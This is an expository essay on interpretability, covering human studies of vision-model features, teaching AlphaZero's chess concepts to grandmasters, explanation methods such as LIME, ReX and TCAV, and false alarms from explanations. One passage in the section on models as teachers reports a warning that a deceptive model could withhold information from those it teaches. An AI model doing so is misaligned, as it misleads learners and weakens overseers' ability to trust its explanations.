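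Their definition leaves open the possibility that people could learn the concepts they now lack, which matters most to the doctor. A distinction qualifies if it has no adequate counterpart among the concepts people have, but people acquire new concepts. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of a gene. A model's distinction might qualify today but not in ten years, and we cannot predict which ones will stop qualifying from an argument that compares properties with descriptions.

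### Asking people to point and to describe

A fairer survey of a model's features would start with those the model relies on most, whether or not anyone has a name for them, and then find out how well people understand them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* for six vision transformers, which are neural networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

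A single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, so Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They took 559 photographs of varied subjects and, for each model, picked the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model and nearly 6,000 different features in all.

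They recruited about 440 people online and kept the results of the 377 who passed their checks on attention and practice, which left about 13,400 responses. To explain a feature, they showed participants an artificial image and nine natural photographs that all activated it strongly, with heatmaps marking where the feature was active in each photograph. Participants then did one of two tasks.

In the localizability task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be. A click scores 50 if the feature was as active at that spot as its average for the whole photograph, and 100 if it was most active there. Suppose the average activity exceeds the activity at 70% of the pixels, and someone clicks on a pixel where the activity exceeds that at 94%. The click covers 24 of the 30 percentage points between the average and the top, or 80%, so it scores 50 + 0.8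 × 50 = 90. Scaling the scores this way makes it possible to compare features that occupy a small area with features spread over most of the image.

In the semanticity task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they used a model that compares text with images to measure how well the description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19 on average, and scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. To score agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

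| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of similar size trained on labelled images, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. But participants did much better than chance on every model, so none of the models relied mainly on features that participants could not understand. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Someone inspecting an explanation of DINOv2 could therefore easily believe they understood a feature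 when they did not.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may match or exceed people partly by developing "superhuman" features, which work well but which people cannot easily understand. Olah's curve predicts something similar for models beyond human level. Colin and colleagues then tested whether interpretability is related to performance more generally, using rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings of the models agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

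| Correlation with performance on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Marking which pixels belong to which kind of thing | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant by the usual standard, so the study would probably have missed a fairly strong relationship. All six correlations for the first two tasks are negative, as one would expect if stronger models were harder to interpret, but the results are also compatible with no relationship.

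DINOv2 and SigLIP classified images about as accurately as CLIP but scored about eight points lower on localizability, so models of similar ability can differ substantially in how well people understand them. DINOv3 was one of the most capable models in the study and scored nearly nine points higher on localizability than DINOv2. Its training explicitly encourages features that respond to a limited part of the image. If Olah's curve exists, developers may be able to move a model off it by changing how they train it.

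Colin and colleagues found that the concentration of features was the best predictor of interpretability, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. When a feature is active over half an image, people have trouble guessing what the active areas have in common. Models also scored higher if they grouped objects into broad categories as people do, though this result was significant on only one of the two datasets used to test it. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, made no detectable difference. Since Colin and colleagues compared many properties across the same six models, some of the strong correlations may be due to chance.

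The sparse autoencoders may also have skewed the comparison, because they never reproduce a network's activity exactly and the study did not examine whatever they left out. They reproduced about 71% of the variation for the two models trained on labelled images and 90% for SigLIP. The six models' ranking by this figure is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on plausibility. The supervised models may have looked easier to understand partly because more of their hard-to-interpret activity was missing. Colin and colleagues reject reconstruction quality as an explanation for the gap, because ViT-S and ViT-B had nearly the same figure but differed by almost six points on localizability. Reconstruction quality could still explain part of the gap, though that comparison shows it cannot explain all of it.

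The participants were also members of the public who saw each feature for the first time and spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole study. A low score means they did not learn the feature from nine photographs. Most of them would also fail to learn the early signs of pneumonia from nine X-rays. To find out whether a feature is beyond people, researchers would have to try to teach it to people who are well prepared to learn it.

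### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess suits such an experiment because centuries of books and recorded games give a good idea of what people know, and programs have long been stronger than any human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity. They were looking for those concepts, but a method that did not start from human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in a domain as narrow as chess.

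*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) looks for machine knowledge that people lack. It uses *H* for the set of human knowledge and *M* for the set of machine knowledge, so *M* − *H* is the knowledge that only machines have. Its best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. In the paper, *M* − *H* also includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so a concept can qualify even if all of its parts are familiar.

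When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and settles on the most favourable. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with inferior ones it had considered, and asked what the chosen one had more of. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network, and looked for weights that satisfy

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*.

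Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the network's internal numbers after *t* moves of the chosen and the inferior continuation. The dot means to multiply each number by its weight and add up the results, which gives the amount of the concept present. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Making it small tends to set most weights to zero, so the concept involves few of the network's numbers. The problem is convex, so a search for the best solution cannot get stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours.

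Suppose the layer has only three numbers. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (2, 3, 1) in the inferior one, and after two moves they are (3, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 2). Weights of zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the chosen continuation must score at least 1 higher. The solution is then *v* = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives 2.5 against 1.5 after one move and 3 against 2 after two. The concept is whatever the second number measures. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

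This procedure produces many candidates, including concepts that people already know and some that apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways. They used positions from late in AlphaZero's development where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved faster than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of its ordinary training. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

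To test whether a concept was novel, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild it from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produced in its network, and then from the same number of patterns that grandmasters' games produced there. The concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction however many patterns the researchers used. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained after the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

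By this measure, AlphaZero's games were more varied, producing 8,269 independent patterns in one late layer of the network, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The board positions themselves showed no such difference, so more varied positions do not explain the gap. Schut and colleagues take the gap as evidence that *M* − *H* is not empty. The evidence is indirect, because a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games. Their filter finds concepts that are uncommon in human play, but checking whether people already know them requires testing people.

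So they recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions and all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. The grandmasters then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and after that tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

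| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and only then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justified this apparent waste of time by weakening the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied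 this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards, and described an idea in a related puzzle as "not natural".

Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The concept was new because it combined them in a position where doing so goes against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero, which had no such training, applies ideas more freely and gives less weight to the value of the pieces. They could describe this concept only loosely, and they doubt that their description captures it fully. The grandmasters still made some progress from examples alone, which is further reason not to assume that people cannot understand a concept just because they cannot put it into words.

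It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise the possibility that studying AlphaZero's solutions only prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong do that anyway. As a control, they also trained the student programs on random positions, but they report no comparable group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck had a large effect on the first scores.

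The sample is also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck an unlikely explanation, but that standard error looks too low. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, it can hardly be less than 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. By a cruder check, there is about a 5% probability of getting at least eight rises by chance alone among the ten concepts where performance changed. The study makes it fairly likely that the grandmasters learned something, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

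Even a much larger study of this kind would not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. The method could find only concepts that take the simple form of a weighted sum, and the filters kept only those that a program could learn from a few examples, so the grandmasters never saw more intricate ones. The study is evidence against the extreme view that people can learn none of what only a superhuman system knows, but it has little bearing on the more moderate view that some of it is beyond them.

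### Models as teachers

The grandmasters had to work out the ideas from fixed examples and could not ask why their own moves were worse. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large language models do the explaining themselves. Its authors, who include Been Kim from the AlphaZero study, imagine a long conversation in which the model tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and chooses its explanations accordingly. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to manage alone but manageable with help.

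In one hypothetical example, a chess program that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It introduces a new concept under an invented name, sets puzzles just within the player's reach and answers questions about them. The invented name draws on earlier work by Hewitt and colleagues, who add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and give it a meaning slightly different from that of any human word. A new word related to "good", for instance, might stand for what the model treats as a good answer. People and the model could then use the new word in conversation even if no one could define it.

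Kim and colleagues offer this as a research programme, and their examples are imaginary. Among the work they build on, the experiment with the grandmasters comes closest to a test. It supports the premise that experts can learn from a superhuman system, but it involved no conversation, so it cannot show that conversation would teach them better. Kim and colleagues expect tests of teaching by conversation to be difficult. Each person's replies shape the rest of the lesson, so no two people receive the same explanation, and it is hard to check whether someone has understood an idea that no human teacher understands.

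They also warn that the method depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could withhold information from its pupils, and even an honest conversation may miss important behaviour. They therefore recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high and deception is possible.

Even an honest teacher can teach people a misleading concept. In the AlphaZero study, learning a concept meant coming to choose the same moves as AlphaZero. That is a reasonable measure in chess, where AlphaZero's results clearly show that its judgement is better. In medicine, the model's judgement may itself be in question. A teacher could train doctors to spot cluster A in a tissue sample, and they would learn to spot it equally well if it were the residue of a stain. The doctors would then understand the model and agree with it, but they and the model could both be wrong at another hospital.

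## How an explanation becomes a verdict that a system is faulty

Few doctors will have time to learn a model's concepts before they decide whether to use it. More often, they will see explanations for a handful of outputs, compare each one with what they know about the disease, and accept or reject the model on that basis. If the explainer or the doctor makes a mistake, the doctor may reject a sound model.

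Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) write in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that an explanation that makes no sense may indicate a fault in the system. They add that a good explanation should reveal what information the model uses, even if people don't find it intuitive. Both points seem right, but a doctor who gets a puzzling explanation still can't tell from them whether the model is at fault.

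### LIME, ReX and TCAV

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one output at a time. LIME divides an image into patches, or a text into words, and makes thousands of altered versions with some of the parts missing. It runs the model on each version and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the parts that remain. The explanation is the set of weights that the formula gives to the parts.

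LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*).

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for an altered version *z*, and *z*′ lists the original parts that *z* still contains. The squared term is the formula's error on that version. The weight π(*z*) makes errors count more on versions closer to the original. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out any formula with more than a fixed number of parts, such as ten.

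Suppose the cancer model gives a cell a score of 1.00 when both protein clusters are present, 0.97 with A alone, 0.95 with B alone and 0 with neither. If all four versions count equally, the best formula is 0.23, plus 0.51 if A is present, plus 0.49 if B is present. This is the 51/49 split that the doctor objected to.

However, the formula describes the model badly. It is wrong by 0.23 on all four versions, and it predicts a score of 1.23 for the original cell. It also implies that removing A would lower the score by 0.51, but the actual drop is 0.05. The model flags a cell if either cluster is present, and a sum of separate weights cannot represent that rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have no faithful explanation of this simple form. They note that LIME can measure how well its formula fits and show the result to the user.

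ReX searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a classifier's answer, because finding the smallest would mean trying every possible set, which would take too long. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests which combinations are enough to preserve the answer when the rest of the image is masked. It divides the rectangles that matter into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It repeats this from many random starting divisions and averages the results to rank the pixels. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, the top-ranked pixels that were enough for the original answer made up about 3% to 5% of the image on average.

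Papers on ReX define a pixel's responsibility in two ways. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses the 1/(1+*n*) formula that gave each protein cluster a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and colleagues divide 1 by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. That would give each cluster a responsibility of 1, because either is enough on its own. If the model needed both clusters, each would have a responsibility of 1 under the older definition and 1/2 under the newer one. A doctor who sees only the numbers could easily misread them.

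There can also be more than one sufficient set. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the classifier to answer "bus", and so was another set of pixels, mostly around the front tyre. Someone shown only the rear tyre as the explanation might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the rest of the bus.

LIME and ReX mark parts of an input, and people must then work out what those parts mean. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from concepts that people choose. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a network that recognises zebras. To test whether stripes affect the network's output, a person collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. TCAV records the network's internal activity for both sets and trains a simple classifier to separate them. The direction *v* that leads most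 directly from the activity for random pictures to the activity for striped ones then represents "striped".

For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV calculates

*S* = ∇*h* · *v*,

where ∇*h* lists how quickly the zebra score rises as each of the network's internal numbers increases. If *S* is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. Any set of pictures produces some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different random sets, typically 500, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The method confirmed that stripes matter for zebras. It also found that a "female" concept mattered when a widely used network recognised aprons, which nobody had intended.

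### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help people reject faulty models comes from an experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

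Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs of wolves and huskies with a classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

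| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students work out what the classifier was using. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Explanations might have made the students better at recognising bad models, or more suspicious of any model whose workings they saw. The experiment could not distinguish between these effects because the students judged only a bad classifier. Some of the change might also have come from spending more time with the same photographs, since no comparison group answered the second set of questions without seeing explanations.

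Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, instead recommend testing whether explanations make people better at a task, with some participants randomly assigned to work without explanations. They recommend this because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. If the task were to accept sound models and reject faulty ones, the experiment could detect false alarms, provided that some of the sound models used features that looked odd.

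Snow is also an easy case, because everyone can see it and knows that a husky standing in snow is still a husky. Once the students understood that the classifier relied on snow, they needed no further evidence to reject it.

### Simulated users who know which features are bad

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran larger tests with simulated users. They trained several models to tell whether book and DVD reviews were positive, then labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed from the review. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy but could not look inside the model. The user removed those features from LIME's simple formula and distrusted the prediction if the formula's answer changed. Simulated users with LIME's explanations identified the trustworthy predictions more accurately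 than those with any of the three other kinds of explanation tested.

In another test, the simulated user had to choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were more common in one class than the other in the training data, but equally common in both in the final test data. They looked for pairs of models that seemed equally accurate on data like the training data but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points in the final test. The simulated user marked any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. LIME again did better than the alternative.

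These are reasonable tests of whether an explainer finds the features that matter to a model. They don't test whether a person can recognise a bad feature, because the simulated users are told which features are bad. A doctor looking at cluster A isn't told this and needs to find out whether A is a bad feature.

If the list were wrong, a better explainer could make the outcome worse. Suppose a simulated user's list included A, even though A is a good marker. A poor explainer might omit A, and the user would accept the model by luck. An accurate explainer would include A every time, so the user would reject good predictions more consistently.

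### Where false alarms come from

People can reject a sound system for three reasons. The explanation may be unfaithful to how the system works. It may be faithful but describe an unfamiliar feature using the nearest human concept. Or people may understand the explanation but mistake something strange for a fault.

The LIME formula for the protein clusters is an unfaithful explanation. A doctor who believed that the score would fall by half without A might reject the model for depending too heavily on one marker, when it works almost as well without A. People can also misread explanations. When Kim and colleagues used heatmaps to show which of two concepts mattered more to a network, people identified the right one only 52% of the time.

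Unfaithful explanations can also hide faults. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined measurements of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers, paired so that the flowers also predicted the diagnosis. The network they trained was 92% accurate on average, but only 81% when the test data lacked the flower measurements, so it used them. For the prediction they examined, LIME identified one important feature, a tumour measurement.

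TCAV shows the problem of the nearest concept most clearly. Suppose the cancer score depends only on the first of two numbers inside the model, and that number tracks cluster A. Then ∇*h* is (1, 0). A pathologist has no examples of A, so they test for smudges, which they suspect the model mistakes for cancer. Smudges have a little in common with A, and their direction *v* is (0.6, 0.8). This gives *S* = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If *S* is 0.6 for every image of a cancerous cell, the TCAV score for smudges is 1, the highest possible.

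A step towards "smudge" inside the network does raise the cancer score, but that score doesn't depend on the second number, which contributes most to the smudge direction. TCAV counts only whether *S* is positive, so a direction of (0.1, 0.995) would also score 1, even though it is almost unrelated to A. Repeating the test with new random pictures wouldn't remove this overlap, because the overlap is real. The pathologist would probably conclude that the model mistakes smudges for cancer.

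LIME has a similar limitation when it divides an image into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no list of patches can express it. If a model relies on an X-ray's exposure settings, which also affect the whole image, a doctor might waste time wondering what was special about the patches LIME picked.

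Even a faithful explanation in clear terms can look wrong. Chen describes how ReX can explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan. It displays a grid of pixels the colour of healthy tissue, spaced so closely that no tumour could fit between them. The grid makes sense once someone explains it, but a doctor who expected a single highlighted region could easily mistake it for a malfunction.

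A common definition of a good model encourages people to treat unfamiliar features as wrong. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if its rules generalise well and conform to experts' knowledge of the problem. When the features are familiar, a model that meets one condition usually meets the other. A model that uses cluster A meets only the first, because experts don't yet know that A indicates cancer. Under this definition, its reasons would be wrong until experts found that out.

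### The pneumonia model and asthma

Doctors should not always defer to an accurate model. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of data their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature one weight.

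The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

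An accurate pattern could have killed people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 6% of those with asthma do, because nearly all of them receive intensive care. Without that care, 25% would die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts 6% for patients with asthma. Testing it on held-back records confirms the figure, because those patients received intensive care too. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send patients with asthma home without the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

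Whether the model is faulty depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a later version a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The asthma pattern helps insurers because they want to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern as well, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by removing that feature, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

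Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, suggests that the 1990s networks had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the system that produced readable rules had not learned those patterns.

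The objection to the asthma rule had stronger evidence behind it than the doctor's objection to cluster A. Reviewers knew from medical evidence that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, and they could trace the surprising pattern to how hospitals treated patients with both. The doctor knows only that A looks harmless, which is weak evidence if nobody has studied A. Both explanations were surprising, so a surprising explanation is a good reason to investigate a model but is not enough to determine whether it is faulty.

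Even with an investigation, the outcome may depend on whether someone thinks of a cause. The readable model also surprisingly rated the youngest adults with cancer as higher risk than older ones. Caruana and colleagues thought differences between childhood and adult cancers could plausibly explain this, and did not propose removing the pattern. For chest pain, they suspected early treatment was the cause and recommended checking before editing the model. Both ideas seem sensible, but a reviewer might have deleted a useful pattern because they couldn't think of a cause, or kept a dangerous one because they thought of a convincing but false cause.

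### Training on approved features

People who dislike a feature need not reject the whole model, since engineers can train it to use other features. In the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, experts mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and training minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × Σ (*A* × *s*)² + λ₂ × Σ θ².

*A* is 1 for a marked part and 0 for any other. *s* measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a small change in that part, so the middle term grows when the model relies on something the experts marked. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term is ordinary regularisation, which keeps the model's internal numbers θ small. Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on the marked parts instead of removing them because experts can be wrong about what matters. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022)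 describes the same approach with marks from users' feedback on explanations.

The method works well when the marks are right. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network was as accurate as it had been without them. In the experiment with tumours and flowers, marking the flower measurements as irrelevant made the network about equally accurate whether or not the test data included them.

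They also tried the penalty on a good feature. They made small coloured images that a network could always classify correctly by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels at the top. The network consistently learned the rule about the corners, but marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch. This did little harm with plenty of training data but lowered accuracy with less, probably because the rule about the top pixels was harder to learn. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. So human guidance can greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs, or increase it, depending on which good feature people favour.

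Ordinary tests may not show whether people have marked the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It relied on words such as "Posting", a header word that appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers then removed many such words by hand, trained a second version, and tested both versions on new posts from the same collection and on web pages about the same subjects.

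| | Posts from the same collection | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Suspect words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Removing the words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the posts but raised it by 11.7 points on the web pages. Anyone who looked only at the posts would think the change had made the classifier worse. Removing a good feature could produce the same fall on the posts, but accuracy on the web pages could fall too. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, also improved the original classifier by marking words to delete. They took just under 11 minutes over three rounds, and with the better way of choosing examples they removed about 200 words. But they could read every word, and most could tell that a header had nothing to do with religion.

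When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that earlier ones relied on most. Experts can then compare several accurate models that work in different ways. On the digits with grey squares, the second model avoided the squares without any human marks. But the experts still have to choose a model, and they may choose the one whose features they recognise.

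Caruana advises leaving suspicious features in during training and then editing the finished model, if people can read and edit it. If engineers removed asthma from the records before training, a related feature such as wheezing might carry some of the same pattern, and reviewers would be less likely to notice it there.

In medical imaging, experts can mark the region of an image that should matter. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested training methods that use such marks. The methods improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the models whose explanations moved closest to the experts' regions did not reliably improve the most. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance is not always in a particular part of the image. For example, the explanation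 for a model that relied on exposure settings could still highlight the region a radiologist would mark.

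## How often explanations accuse sound systems and clear faulty ones

To measure how often explanations mislead people, researchers need models whose faults they already know. With an ordinary model, they cannot tell whether an odd explanation is a false alarm until they find out by other means what the model relies on. Several teams have therefore planted faults in models and checked whether explanation methods reveal them.

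### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images.

The researchers built models for three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. For each task they picked one class and altered its training images by adding a text tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the letters "MGH" on the images of children who had not reached puberty, so a model could recognise that class by the tag alone.

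The researchers defined a spurious score to check whether a model had learned to do this. They took images that lacked the mark and that the model did not put in the marked class, then added the mark. The score is the share of these that the model then puts in the marked class. For example, if adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the marks, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three marks and every class.

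They then compared the explanations of faulty and sound models with these measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A faulty model's explanation of a marked image, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the mark | The explainer finds the fault when the inspector has a marked image |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models' explanations of unmarked images | An inspector with only unmarked images would notice nothing |
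| False alarm | Faulty and sound models' explanations of marked images | A sound model looks like a faulty one |
| False alarm against the ideal | A sound model's explanation of a marked image, and the ideal explanation for a faulty model | The explainer highlights a mark that the model ignores |

For feature attributions, the scores express how alike two heatmaps look. Identical images score 1, and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested four explainers that all start from the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. These were the results for hand X-rays:

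| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
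| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The explainers highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a model ignored it. With the plain gradient, the match to the ideal explanation was 0.65 for faulty models and 0.56 for sound ones, a difference too small to help an inspector much. For dog breeds the order was reversed, with 0.71 for faulty models and 0.76 for sound ones. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag in all three tasks and also the most prone to false alarms. Earlier research had found that explainers of its type depend little on a network's later layers, so it may highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the model uses it.

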